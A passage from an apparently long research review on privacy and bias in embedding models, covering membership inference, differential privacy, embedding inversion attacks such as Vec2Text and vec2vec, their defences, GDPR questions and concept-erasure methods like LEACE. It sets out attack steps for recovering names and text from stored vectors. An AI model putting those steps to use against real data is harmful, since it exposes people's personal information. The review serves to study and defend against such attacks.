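A more serious problem is that all the non-members came from other datasets. BUTQDB's monitors took 1,000 readings a second and SHAREE's took 128, and the researchers converted all the recordings to 250, which can leave traces that an encoder detects. The attack measures whether a recording resembles others from the training dataset, so it could succeed by recognising the equipment even if the encoder had memorised no one. Wang, Chakrabarty and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that discovering which hospital supplied the data is itself a realistic threat.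 That is reasonable, but it leaves open whether an attacker could tell a patient in the training set from another patient at the same hospital. Repeating the attack with an encoder that had never trained on the dataset would show how much of its success depends on the equipment.

Correct predictions about a patient's health can be just as hard to interpret. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025) tested a model trained on coded hospital records that can both produce vectors and forecast a patient's future codes. The researchers counted a sensitive diagnosis as predicted if it appeared in more than 30% of the model's forecasts for a patient. Given only demographic details such as age, the model never predicted a sensitive diagnosis. Given the first 50 codes of a record, it predicted mental illness for 202 patients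 and was correct for 72% of them.

Some of these predictions were medically sound. The model predicted HIV for a patient with a very low count of one type of immune cell, as a doctor might. The researchers were more suspicious when it predicted alcohol abuse for a 48-year-old whose record showed little except a history of falls. But falls are arguably a clue too, and only a comparison with a model trained without the patient's data could show whether this one had memorized the diagnosis.

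### Cheap defences

Removing duplicates from the corpus is an obvious start. Duan, Khona and colleagues cite earlier findings that repetition is a main cause of memorisation in language models. Deduplication probably helps with encoders too, but it can't protect an unusual record that appears only once. Wang, Dziedzic and colleagues found that wrongly captioned pairs were still the most memorised when their model saw each pair only once.

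Training for fewer epochs may reduce memorisation with little drop in accuracy. In one of the SSLMem experiments, accuracy levelled off after a few hundred epochs while memorisation kept rising. Changing the loss function can also help. VICReg has a setting that controls how strongly training pulls two views of a photograph together, and raising it well above the recommended value greatly reduced the déjà vu score with minimal effect on accuracy.

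Many image encoders have a few extra layers at the end, called the projector, which developers use in training and usually discard afterwards. Meehan and colleagues measured most of their results on the projector's output. Using the vectors from before the projector greatly lowered the déjà vu score and generally improved accuracy, but the researchers could still reconstruct some training images from those vectors. Fine-tuning was less dependable, because the score fell at first but had risen almost to its original level after 20 epochs. However, the researchers fine-tuned on the same photographs they had used in pre-training, which may have reinforced the encoder's memorization of them.

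### Differentially private training

None of these defences comes with a guarantee. Differential privacy does, by limiting how much any one record can affect the trained model. A training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible models,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

A smaller ε gives stronger protection, and δ is a tiny allowance for failure. If S is the set of models that would lead an attacker to declare the record a member, the definition gives

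TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ

With ε = 1 and a false-positive rate of 1%, no attack can have a true-positive rate much above 2.7%. With ε = 8, a common choice for image encoders, e^ε is about 2,981, so the formula rules out almost nothing. Only experiments can show how much protection an encoder has at that level. The guarantee covers one record at a time, so it is much weaker for a person whose CV appears ten times in the corpus. This is another reason to deduplicate.

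The standard method, DP-SGD, computes a gradient for each training example, which is the direction in which that example would move the model's parameters. If the gradient is longer than a limit C, DP-SGD shortens it to C. It then adds up the gradients, adds random noise in proportion to C, and updates the model with the result. This limits how far any one example can move the model in each update, and the noise hides most of that movement.

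DP-SGD doesn't work well with contrastive training. Each image affects the loss of every other image in its batch, so shortening one gradient doesn't limit that image's influence. Yu, Sanjabi and colleagues (*ViP*, 2023) instead used a masked autoencoder, which treats each image separately, and trained it on 400 million web images with ε = 8. A linear classifier on its vectors reached 55.7% accuracy on ImageNet, about the same as AlexNet, a network from 2012.

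Other experiments also found large losses of accuracy:

| Experiment | Privacy | Accuracy with privacy | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network trained on ImageNet (2022) | ε = 10 | 47.9% | 75% |
| Best result for ImageNet from scratch (as of 2024) | ε = 8 | 39.2% | 88% |
| Masked autoencoder on CIFAR-10 | ε = 20 | 54.2% | 69.4% |
| Masked autoencoder on CIFAR-10 | ε = 8 | 33.7% | 69.4% |

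The first row comes from *Toward Training at ImageNet Scale with Differential Privacy* (2022), the second from *Differentially Private Representation Learning via Image Captioning* (2024) and the others from Wang, Kaleem and colleagues. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the average SSLMem score fell from 0.307 to 0.182 and then 0.107, so privacy reduced memorisation. But CIFAR-10 is a hard test for DP-SGD, which works best when each update averages the noise over a very large batch. Performance probably also suffers unevenly across examples, because unusual ones tend to have the longest gradients, which DP-SGD shortens the most.

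Starting from a model pre-trained without differential privacy avoids most of the loss of accuracy. *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification* (2023) cites a model that other researchers pre-trained on a huge Google dataset and then fine-tuned privately, reaching 81.1% on ImageNet with ε = 1. *Pre-training Differentially Private Models with Limited Public Data* (2024) continued pre-training an existing encoder with privacy and improved its accuracy by 0.3 to 2 points. In both cases, the privacy guarantee covers only the data added in the private stage. Researchers call the earlier data "public", but the audit of CommonPool found passports and résumés in public web data.

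In *Mitigating Membership Inference in Intermediate Representations with Differentially Private Training*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026) modify DP-SGD to try to get more protection from the same amount of noise. They note that a network's deeper layers usually leak more about membership. They first train a similar network on public data and attack each of its layers to see which are most vulnerable. During private training, they shrink those layers' share of each gradient, so the fixed noise hides more of it. Each gradient's total length still can't exceed C, so ε doesn't change.

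On photographs of celebrities, an attack on the most vulnerable layer was right 72.4% of the time when the network was trained without privacy. At ε = 8, ordinary DP-SGD lowered this to 68.5% and the layer-wise version to 65.6%. The layer-wise version achieved this partly by protecting the first layer less. The attack was right 60.6% of the time there, compared with 57.1% under ordinary DP-SGD. The layer-wise version was about as accurate as other private methods, but the researchers don't compare its accuracy with that of a network trained without privacy. They tested it on classifiers trained with labels, so its benefit for encoders pre-trained without labels is still unknown.

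## Can stored embeddings reveal the text or person behind them, and are they personal data in law?

Embedding inversion, the reconstruction of an input from its embedding alone, threatens people whose text is run through the finished encoder, whereas memorisation and membership inference threaten people whose records were in the training corpus. The job applicant is exposed to inversion if the employer keeps the vector of her résumé, even if the corpus contained nothing about her. Pre-training contributes to this risk because an encoder that learns to fill in missing words has to keep track of names, dates and word order, and much of that detail ends up in the vector.

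Companies often keep such vectors in a vector database, which finds the stored items closest in meaning to a query. Many rent the database from a hosting company, and some send that company only the vectors and keep the text themselves. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) describes a common assumption that this protects privacy because a vector captures a text's meaning and discards its wording.

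### Guess, embed, compare, correct

An attacker who has a vector z, and can use the encoder E that produced it, looks for the text x that maximises

cos(E(x), z)

Nobody can try every possible text. Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, trained two language models to do the search, in a method called Vec2Text:

1. The first model reads z and guesses a text. It has learned to do this from millions of public passages and their vectors.
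2. The attacker runs the guess through the encoder.
3. The second model receives z, the guess's vector, the difference between the two, and the guess itself. It writes a corrected text.
4. The attacker repeats steps 2 and 3 until the vectors match or stop getting closer.

One test passage gave the birth of the artist Nabo Gass as 25 August 1954 in Ebingen, Germany. The attack's first guess was 11 August 1974 in Erlangen, and its embedding had a cosine similarity of 0.85 to the passage's. The second guess was 18 August 1954 in "Egeland" (0.99). The third was missing only a comma, and the fourth was exact (1.00). After 50 rounds, a version of the attack that embedded each guess had recovered 52% of passages exactly, compared with 4% for a version that corrected its guesses without embedding them.

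The method works on short texts because a vector can hold far more information than they contain. Specifying 32 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 32,000 takes at most about 480 bits, while a vector of 768 16-bit numbers can hold 12,288 bits. Different short texts can therefore easily have different vectors, and a guess whose vector matches exactly is almost certainly right. The extra capacity doesn't guarantee this, since an encoder could ignore some words, and earlier researchers had found pairs of unrelated texts with similar vectors. But Morris and colleagues saw no sign that such collisions hindered the attack.

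### How much an attacker can recover

In their best setting, Morris and colleagues recovered 92% of 32-token Wikipedia passages exactly. They ran the attack on GTR-base, an open encoder, for 50 rounds and kept several candidate texts in each round. With OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, they recovered 61% of passages of about 32 tokens but only 8% of passages averaging 81 tokens. In *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025) repeated the best setting and recovered 94%. They also found that the attack is much less effective on texts of a different length from those it was trained on.

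A two-page résumé is far longer than any of these passages, but search systems often split documents into short pieces and store a vector for each. The piece with the applicant's name and address could be about as long as these passages.

An attacker can identify someone without recovering the text exactly. Morris and colleagues also attacked embeddings of hospital notes. The notes were shortened to 32 tokens, and earlier researchers had replaced the deleted names with invented ones. The attack recovered only 26% of the notes exactly, but 89% of the full names. Seputis and colleagues tried to recover leaked passwords, which have little meaning for an encoder to capture. They recovered 36% of the easy passwords, 22% of the medium ones and 4% of the hard ones from the ada-002 vectors, but none from the GTR-base vectors.

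Elaasar and Lopes tested two commercial encoders alongside GTR-base, using 800 texts of 60 to 80 characters in each category. The table shows the share of texts that Vec2Text recovered exactly, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces.

| | GTR-base | Mistral's mistral-embed | OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 14.8% | 31.6% | 47.4% |
| General instructions | 11.1% | 18.5% | 24.5% |
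| Wikipedia passages | 9.0% | 9.9% | 14.4% |
| Short pieces of code | 6.0% | 7.0% | 9.8% |

The health-related texts were instructions to a chatbot that contained words like "symptom", not patients' records. Many may have had similar wording, which would make them easier to guess. Elaasar and Lopes trained each attack only once and did not measure how often it recovered names, numbers or other sensitive details.

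A stronger attack could exceed these percentages. Elaasar and Lopes used a fairly weak version that made at most five rounds of corrections and kept a single candidate. On GTR-base it never exceeded 15%, although Morris and colleagues had reached 92% on the same encoder with more rounds, more candidates and an attack trained specifically on 32-token passages.

### What the attacker needs

Vec2Text needs access to the encoder and a large set of training texts. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes newer methods that need less preparation. In ALGEN, the attacker trains a text generator on their own encoder's vectors, then uses a small number of leaked vectors to learn a linear map from the victim's vector space to their own. Zero2Text requires no training in advance. A language model proposes sentences, and the attack learns to score them against the target while it runs. Both ALGEN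 and Zero2Text still have to query the victim's encoder.

Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, removed even that requirement. They assume that the attacker has stolen a database of vectors and doesn't know which encoder made them. Their method, vec2vec, learns to translate these vectors into the space of an encoder the attacker has, without needing any text whose vectors from both encoders are known. Training rewards translations that resemble the second encoder's own vectors, return close to the original vectors when translated back, and preserve the similarity between each pair of originals.

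Jha and colleagues tested translations between pairs of five text encoders. On Wikipedia text, the translated vector was closer to the correct one than to about 8,000 others between 82% and 100% of the time, depending on the pair. On hospital records, the range was from 1% to 100%, and the perfect scores came from two encoders built on the same base model. The attack needs many vectors from the unknown encoder. With 50,000 it worked nearly as well as with a million, but with 10,000 it almost never found the right match.

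The researchers then ran an inversion tool on translated vectors of 50 emails from the energy company Enron. For the best pair of encoders, GPT-4o classified the output for 80% of the emails as revealing some information about them. This is a much weaker standard than exact recovery. For an email that said an expense report was ready for approval, the output mentioned an upcoming expense statement. A thief could still use such output to decide which vectors to spend more effort on.

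### Adding noise, and removing it

The simplest defence is to add a random number, with standard deviation σ, to each number in the vector before storing it. Morris and colleagues found that σ = 0.01 lowered the quality of search results by about 2% and reduced their attack's BLEU score to 13% of its previous value. BLEU measures how many short word sequences the attack's output shares with the original text. With σ = 0.1, search stopped working. The paper's full results show the average search score falling from about 0.30 to almost zero, although the main text says that search still works with this much noise.

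A little noise can hurt an attacker more than a search engine. If a vector has 768 numbers and a length of 1, adding noise with σ = 0.01 to each number moves the vector by about 0.01 × √768, or 0.28. But a search compares the vector with a query only along the query's direction, so the noise changes their similarity by only about 0.01, which seldom affects which documents come first. An attacker has to detect much finer differences, such as the one between 18 August and 25 August.

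Morris and colleagues warned that their attack might do better if it were trained on noisy vectors. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) built such an attack in *Denoising-Aware Inversion*. They first train a network to remove noise from vectors, then train Vec2Text on the cleaned vectors. The attacker never sees a clean vector, so the network can't learn by comparing its output with the original. Instead, the researchers use Stein's unbiased risk estimate, a statistical method that estimates the network's expected error from the noisy vectors alone if the attacker knows the noise level, σ. If the encoder adds fresh noise each time, the attacker can estimate σ to within about 1% by submitting the same text ten times.

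On GTR-base, with texts of up to 32 tokens, the results were as follows:

| Vectors | Attack | BLEU (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | Vec2Text | 63 |
| σ = 0.01 | Vec2Text trained on clean vectors | 13 |
| σ = 0.01 | Vec2Text trained on noisy vectors | 19 |
| σ = 0.01 | Denoising attack | 49 |
| σ = 0.02 | Denoising attack | 40 |

Adding noise of 0.01 cuts reconstruction by almost four-fifths if the attacker ignores the noise, but by less than a quarter if the attacker prepares for it. Doubling the noise adds only modest protection.

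### More selective defences

Tsai, Hsiao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding Inversion Attacks*, put more of the noise where it matters. The owner of the data names a concept to protect, such as diseases. The method, SPARSE, embeds sentences with and without the words for that concept, learns which of the vector's numbers change most, and adds most of the noise to those. It satisfies a version of differential privacy in which the guarantee weakens as two inputs become less alike:

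P(M(x) ∈ S) ≤ e^(ε·d(x, x′)) · P(M(x′) ∈ S)

Here M adds the noise, S is any set of outputs, and d is the distance between the two inputs' vectors. The next table compares SPARSE with ordinary noise, which is spread evenly over the vector. The test measures how well the vectors predict whether sentences have similar meanings, and leakage is the share of sensitive words that Vec2Text recovered.

| ε | Leakage, even noise / SPARSE | Quality, even noise / SPARSE |
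|---|---|---|
| No noise | 60% | 74 |
| 40 | 48% / 48% | 74 / 74 |
| 20 | 38% / 37% | 72 / 73 |
| 10 | 22% / 19% | 61 / 65 |
| 5 | 7% / 4% | 29 / 34 |

SPARSE is better at every level, but mostly by a few points, and neither method makes leakage small without a serious loss of quality. On a financial search task, ε = 10 reduced quality by about a third with either method. SPARSE had a larger advantage on hospital notes, where at ε = 10 Vec2Text recovered words revealing the patient's sex 28% of the time with SPARSE, 43% with even noise and 88% with no noise.

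The 28% figure measures how often the attack writes the right word. It doesn't mean that sex has become hard to infer, since a coin toss would be right about half the time, and a probe trained on the noisy vectors might still do much better. Tsai and colleagues published before the denoising attack, so nobody knows how SPARSE would fare against an attacker who learned the shape of its noise.

Rounding the numbers is an even easier defence. When Seputis and colleagues stored each number in 8 bits, Vec2Text's BLEU score on a collection of debate arguments fell from 59 to 19, with no loss of search quality. On short questions from the website Quora, it fell only from 36 to 27. However, the researchers used an attack trained on unrounded vectors. Because rounding isn't random, an attacker could round the training vectors in exactly the same way.

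Feng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases*, replace a document's vector with the vectors of questions that the document could answer. A language model writes the questions, and the database stores the vectors of ten of them, shuffled among those of other documents. The owner keeps a private list of which question belongs to which document. Averaged over ten datasets, an attacker's output shared 27% of its words with the original document, compared with 40% for noise of 0.01 and 91% with no defence. An attacker who knew about the defence and combined several questions reached 34%. The average search score fell from 0.431 to 0.415 with this defence and to 0.429 with noise.

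This hides a document's wording better than its facts. A useful question about the applicant's résumé might mention her employer or the ballet school, and the attacker may recover that question. Together, the ten questions contained 48% to 80% of the original document's words, depending on the dataset. Feng, Ma and colleagues also reject an earlier proposal to multiply every vector by a secret number, because an attacker can undo the multiplication by rescaling the vectors to length 1.

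Elaasar and Lopes recommend giving stored vectors the same access controls and deletion dates that the original text would have. Unlike adding noise to the vectors, these measures don't reduce search quality. They can stop outsiders from obtaining the vectors, but they can't protect the vectors from the company that hosts the database.

### Stored vectors as personal data

The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Whether someone is identifiable depends on all the means that the data holder or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to identify them, given the cost, the time required and the available technology.

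The applicant's vector is personal data in the employer's hands, even if nobody could ever invert it, because the employer stores it under her name or application number and uses it to judge her. It is harder to say whether vectors are personal data for a hosting company that receives only them and meaningless codes.

The EU Court of Justice considered a similar arrangement in *EDPS v SRB*, decided in September 2025. The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from a Spanish bank's shareholders and creditors. It passed some of them to the consultancy Deloitte, with codes in place of names. The Court held that pseudonymised data like these may not be personal data for a recipient who has no realistic way of identifying the people who wrote the comments. But the agency could identify them, so its duty to inform them of the data's recipients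 applied whether or not Deloitte could identify them too.

By the same reasoning, the employer has to tell applicants about the hosting company when collecting their résumés. Whether the vectors are personal data *for the hosting company* depends partly on whether it can recover the résumé text by inversion. Removing the name from the database entry achieves little if the résumé included the name and the company can recover it from the vector. If the employer deletes names and addresses before embedding, the company has a better argument that the vectors are not personal data for it, although an unusual career can also identify someone.

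In November 2025, the European Commission proposed writing this relative approach into the GDPR's definition of personal data as part of its Digital Omnibus. Under the proposal, information would not be personal data for an organisation that can't reasonably identify the person, even if a later recipient could. In February 2026, the EU's data protection authorities urged legislators to reject the new definition, arguing that it goes further than the Court did. The proposal is still under negotiation, so the existing definition and the Court's reading of it apply. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which is already in force, did not change the definition.

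### Is the encoder itself personal data?

A model's weights raise a different question, because the people concerned are those in the training corpus. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a discussion paper in July 2024 that a large language model stores no personal data. It said that training breaks text into fragments and retains only abstract mathematical relationships between them, and that extracting anything about a person may take disproportionate effort. On this view, people could exercise their rights over a system's inputs and outputs but could not demand changes to the model, and unlawful training would not make it unlawful for another company to use the model.

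The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, took a different position in Opinion 28/2024 that December. It said that regulators can't assume a model trained on personal data is anonymous and should decide case by case. A model qualifies as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that somebody will extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model, or obtain such data by querying it, intentionally or not. The Board expects developers to document tests against attacks such as membership inference and the reconstruction of training data. If a model isn't anonymous, unlawful training can affect whether another company may lawfully deploy it.

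Hong and colleagues also argue that legal risks from the personal information in CommonPool may pass to models trained on it, and they criticise privacy laws that exempt "publicly available" information.

The two authorities disagree partly about facts that researchers can test. Hamburg's argument is strongest for general patterns, like the link between nurses and "she", which don't concern any particular person. It is weaker for memorised records, and it doesn't easily apply to stored vectors, since each comes from one document and often from one person.

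### Measuring the likelihood

The Board gave no number for "insignificant", so the risk an organisation reports depends heavily on what it measures. An organisation that counted only exact matches in the hospital notes would have reported a 26% risk, although the attack recovered 89% of the full names. An average can also mislead, because the Board requires the likelihood to be insignificant for every person in the training data. For stored vectors, a test on long documents could suggest a low risk even if the vector of a short passage containing a name and address remained easy to invert.

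Cost is part of the legal test, and these attacks cost little. Elaasar and Lopes took about two and a half days on five graphics processors to train their attack on OpenAI's encoder. In 2023, Morris and colleagues put the cost of embedding five million training passages at $35.

The answer can also change while the vectors stay the same. In 2023, a company that added noise of 0.01 to its vectors could have cited evidence that the best published attack recovered very little. Since August 2026, a published method can recover from those same vectors most of what was readable without the noise. The company would have to repeat its assessment, and it can't add more noise to copies that somebody has already taken.

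## How is a sensitive attribute removed from representations?

An employer that can't retrain its encoder can still edit the vectors the encoder produces. In concept erasure, the employer passes each vector x (called z in the earlier examples) through a function r, chosen so that nobody can predict an attribute such as sex from r(x). The scoring model then receives r(x) instead of x. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) specifies that r needs only the vector as input, so r also works for applicants who never stated their sex.

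The aim is to remove the attribute and change as little else as possible. Replacing every vector with zeros would erase sex perfectly, but it would leave the recruiter with no information for ranking candidates. The best-understood methods use only linear algebra and, as Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) note in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, protect only against linear predictors. A nonlinear probe can often still recover the attribute.

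### Deleting directions

The simplest eraser deletes one direction. If v is a vector of length 1 that points along the attribute, then

r(x) = x − (v·x)v

removes the part of x that lies along v. Bolukbasi and colleagues did this to word vectors, using a direction built from pairs like she–he. Directions chosen by hand miss a lot. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, deleted ten of them from GloVe vectors, and a linear classifier could still tell stereotypically male words from stereotypically female ones 81% of the time. After they deleted ten directions learned from data, its accuracy was 54%.

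Their method is called iterative nullspace projection (INLP):

1. Train a linear classifier, with weights w, to predict the attribute from the vectors.
2. Delete the direction w from every vector. The classifier now gives everyone the same answer.
3. Train a new classifier on the altered vectors, delete its direction too, and repeat until no classifier beats guessing the majority class.
4. Combine the deletions into one matrix and apply it to every new vector.

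INLP can delete far more than necessary. For example, an encoder might have only two outputs, x₁ and x₂, and be applied to equal numbers of male and female applicants. Women average +1 on x₁ and men average −1, while both average 0 on x₂. The covariance matrix of the outputs is [[2, 1], [1, 2]]. If a is +1 for a woman and −1 for a man, the cross-covariance between (x₁, x₂) and a is (1, 0).

Only x₁ differs between the sexes on average, but x₂ still helps to predict sex. The two outputs tend to rise together within each sex, so a high x₁ is stronger evidence that an applicant is a woman when x₂ is low. The best linear regression therefore weights x₁ and x₂ in the ratio 2 to −1. If INLP uses linear regression as its classifier, it first deletes the direction given by those weights. The averages for women and men still differ along the one remaining direction, so INLP deletes that as well, and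 every applicant ends up with the vector (0, 0).

Real encoders have hundreds of dimensions, so they lose a smaller share of their information. Even so, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues ran 300 rounds of removal on BERT's vectors for biographies.

Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, avoid this waste by treating erasure as a game between a predictor and an eraser:

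min over θ, max over P, of Σ loss(aₙ, θ·Pxₙ)

The predictor picks weights θ to make its errors small, and the eraser picks a projection P to make them large. P may delete only k directions, and the user picks the smallest k that works. For linear regression with k = 1, the eraser's best choice is provably to delete the direction of the cross-covariance between the vectors and the sensitive attribute. In the example, that direction is (1, 0), so each applicant's vector becomes (0, x₂) in a single step.

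"Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure" reports no formula for the best projection for classification, so its method, R-LACE, searches for that projection by alternating small improvements to the classifier's parameters θ and the projection P. The search is difficult because the average of two projections usually isn't a projection, so R-LACE allows such averages during the search. On GloVe vectors, deleting one direction lowered a linear classifier's accuracy to almost 50%, which INLP had not done after deleting 20.

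### Linear guardedness

Vectors linearly guard an attribute if, for every convex loss function, such as the one used in logistic regression, no linear predictor b + w·x has a lower average loss than the best constant guess. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) prove that this is true exactly when the covariance between the vectors and the attribute is zero.

Logistic regression shows why. Let a be 1 for women and 0 for men, and let p be the share of women. A model with w = 0 ignores the vectors and gives everyone the probability p. The gradient of its loss with respect to w is

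average of (p − a)x = −Cov(x, a)

If Cov(x, a) isn't zero, moving w slightly in its direction lowers the loss, so a linear predictor can do better than the constant guess. If Cov(x, a) is zero, the gradient is also zero, and because the loss is convex, the constant guess already minimizes it.

Cov(x, a) also equals p(1 − p) times the difference between women's and men's mean vectors, so it is zero exactly when the means are equal. This extends the result to other convex losses. By Jensen's inequality, a linear predictor's average loss on a group is at least its loss at the group's mean vector. If the groups have the same mean, the predictor therefore can't do better than a constant guess.

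An eraser therefore has to make the difference in means exactly zero. Shrinking it isn't enough, because if r divides x₁ by ten, a new probe can use a weight ten times as large. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) tested, on three language models, an edit that shrinks directions without deleting them. Newly trained linear probes averaged 89.3% balanced accuracy both before and after the edit.

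Linear guardedness gives women and men the same average on every linear score, but it doesn't guarantee demographic parity. A shortlist depends on who scores above a cut-off. If women's scores vary more than men's, women will be over-represented among both the highest and lowest scorers.

### LEACE

Many erasers achieve linear guardedness. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the one that changes the vectors least. Its formula is

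r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − E[x])

LEACE first subtracts the mean vector E[x] from x and multiplies the result by the whitening matrix W, which rescales the data so that its directions are uncorrelated and have a variance of 1. It then applies P, the orthogonal projection onto the column space of WΣ, where Σ is the cross-covariance between the vectors and the attribute. This picks out the part that is correlated with the attribute. LEACE uses W⁺ to convert that part back to the original scale, then subtracts it from x.

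In the two-dimensional example, the means are zero and

W = [[0.789, −0.211], [−0.211, 0.789]]

WΣ = (0.789, −0.211)

P = [[0.933, −0.25], [−0.25, 0.067]]

W⁺PW = [[1, −0.5], [0, 0]]

LEACE therefore subtracts x₁ − x₂/2 from the first output and nothing from the second:

| Method | New vector | Mean squared change |
|---|---|---|
| INLP with linear regression, two rounds | (0, 0) | 4 |
| Plain projection | (0, x₂) | 2 |
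| LEACE | (x₂/2, x₂) | 1.5 |

LEACE replaces x₁ with x₂/2, the best linear prediction of x₁ from x₂. x₂ has no covariance with sex, so x₂/2 has none either. The LEACE figure is the variance of x₁ − x₂/2, which is 2 − 1 + 0.5 = 1.5.

Plain projection changes the points more than linear guardedness requires. It moves each point to the nearest point on the line x₁ = 0, but guardedness requires only that the eraser remove the direction in which the group means differ. LEACE moves each point along that direction to the line x₁ = x₂/2, which is closer than x₁ = 0 on average because x₁ and x₂ tend to rise together.

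The plain projection in the table is the mean projection described earlier. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) found that it hid gender in word vectors about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changed words' nearest neighbours less. However, INLP did better on the WEAT, perhaps because its extra rounds also remove associations that a linear gender classifier doesn't need.

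### The original tests

The INLP, R-LACE and LEACE papers all test their methods on BERT's vectors for the Bias in Bios biographies. BERT dates from 2018, so these results are now mainly of historical interest. The gap in the table is the root mean square, over 28 occupations, of the difference between men's and women's true-positive rates.

| Method | Accuracy of linear probe for sex | Accuracy for occupation | Gap in points |
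|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, 1 direction (2022 test) | 99.3% → 99.0% | 79.1% → 79.1% | 14.5 → 13.7 |
| INLP, 100 directions (2022 test) | 99.3% → 53.2% | 79.1% → 71.9% | 14.5 → 9.9 |
| R-LACE, 1 direction (2022 test) | 99.3% → 52.5% | 79.1% → 78.9% | 14.5 → 10.9 |
| LEACE, occupation classifier unchanged | to chance | 79.3% → 77.3% | 19.8 → 8.4 |
| LEACE, occupation classifier retrained | to chance | 79.3% → 78.1% | 19.8 → 15.8 |

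In the original INLP test in 2020, occupation accuracy fell from 80.9% to 75.2%, and the gap fell from 18.4 points to 9.5. The starting gaps differ between papers, so comparisons are rough.

R-LACE hid gender from linear probes with almost no loss of task accuracy, but about three-quarters of the gap between men and women remained. In a version of BERT fine-tuned to recognise occupations, it cut the probe's accuracy at predicting gender from 97% to 55%, but the gap fell only from 12.3 points to 11.7. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues conclude that the link between the predictability of gender and inequality in the decisions is not clear-cut.

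With LEACE, retraining the occupation classifier undid most of the improvement. LEACE equalises the average vectors of all men and all women, but men and women in the same occupation can still differ, and the retrained classifier probably used those differences. The INLP researchers had anticipated this problem, so in each round they trained the sex classifier on a single randomly chosen occupation, to hide sex within occupations too.

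Erasure also weakened stereotyped associations in word vectors. Removing one direction with R-LACE roughly halved the WEAT effect size for mathematics and art, from 1.57 to 0.80. After INLP, none of the three associations tested was significant, though stereotyped words kept many of their old neighbours.

### Protecting the task

If men and women tend to have different occupations, deleting the direction for sex also deletes information about occupation. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues measured this effect by using INLP to remove dialect from representations of tweets, which were then used to predict mood. When each dialect made up half of the happy tweets, accuracy on mood fell from 76% to 75%. When one dialect made up 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones, it fell from 84% to 67%.

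*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) introduces SPLICE (later renamed SPLINCE), which adds a constraint to LEACE that the covariance between the vectors and the task label must not change. If this covariance is (1, 1) in the two-dimensional example, SPLICE must remove (1, 0) and leave (1, 1) unchanged, so it maps (x₁, x₂) to (x₂, x₂).

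Plain projection, LEACE and SPLICE give (0, x₂), (x₂/2, x₂) and (x₂, x₂). All three contain only x₂, so a linear classifier trained on any of them can make the same predictions. Holstege and colleagues prove more generally that erasers deleting the same directions lead to identical predictions if the developer retrains a linear classifier without regularisation (a penalty on large weights). An employer that retrains this way gains nothing by choosing SPLICE or LEACE over plain projection.

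The choice matters if the classifier stays fixed or uses regularisation. Retraining is usually impractical for large language models, so Holstege and colleagues edited only the last layer of Llama 2 7B. They measured how much the model's odds of writing "he" instead of "she" depended on gender stereotypes about words such as "plumber" and on the factual gender of words such as "waiter" and "waitress".

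| Llama 2 7B | Odds multiplied per unit of stereotype | Odds multiplied per unit of fact |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 3.6 | 15.7 |
| LEACE | 0.85 | 12.1 |
| SPLICE | 0.79 | 24.3 |

A value of 1 means no effect. Both SPLICE and LEACE removed the stereotype and even slightly reversed it. SPLICE also increased the model's reliance on facts, rather than just preserving it. In Llama 3 8B, however, the factual figure fell from 19.0 to 13.4 with SPLICE and to 7.7 with LEACE. The researchers also report that SPLICE sometimes fails when applied to a model's middle layers.

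He, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that erasing an attribute across the whole population is often the wrong goal. They used an existing set of chest X-rays from New Zealand to simulate a hospital that shares vectors for detecting a collapsed lung. The hospital wants to hide which patients had a chest tube, a treatment for that condition. About 88% of the X-rays with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without.

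Suppose that, among patients with a collapsed lung, a linear score for the condition has the same average with and without a chest tube, and that the same is true among patients without the condition. Patients with tubes have the condition far more often, so their overall average must be higher. LEACE makes the overall averages equal, which it can do only by making the score useless or by making it depend on the tube among patients with the same diagnosis.

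Their variant, TC-LEACE, equalises the means separately among patients with and without a collapsed lung. It deletes at most two directions. The table shows AUROCs for linear classifiers on new patients, using vectors from the chest X-ray encoder RAD-DINO:

| | No erasure | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting a collapsed lung | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Detecting a tube among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |

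TC-LEACE avoided about three-quarters of the loss in diagnostic performance, but it did not hide the tube any better than LEACE on new patients. Its guarantee covers this comparison but applies only to the data used for fitting, which included only about 100 X-rays with a tube and no collapsed lung. On photographs of celebrities, where most of the 85 pairs of attributes were only weakly associated, the improvement over LEACE was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

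An employer could use LEACE to equalize the average scores of women and men, which is similar to demographic parity. It could instead use TC-LEACE to equalize them separately among qualified and unqualified applicants, which is closer to equal opportunity but requires reliable labels for who is qualified.

### Erasing at every layer

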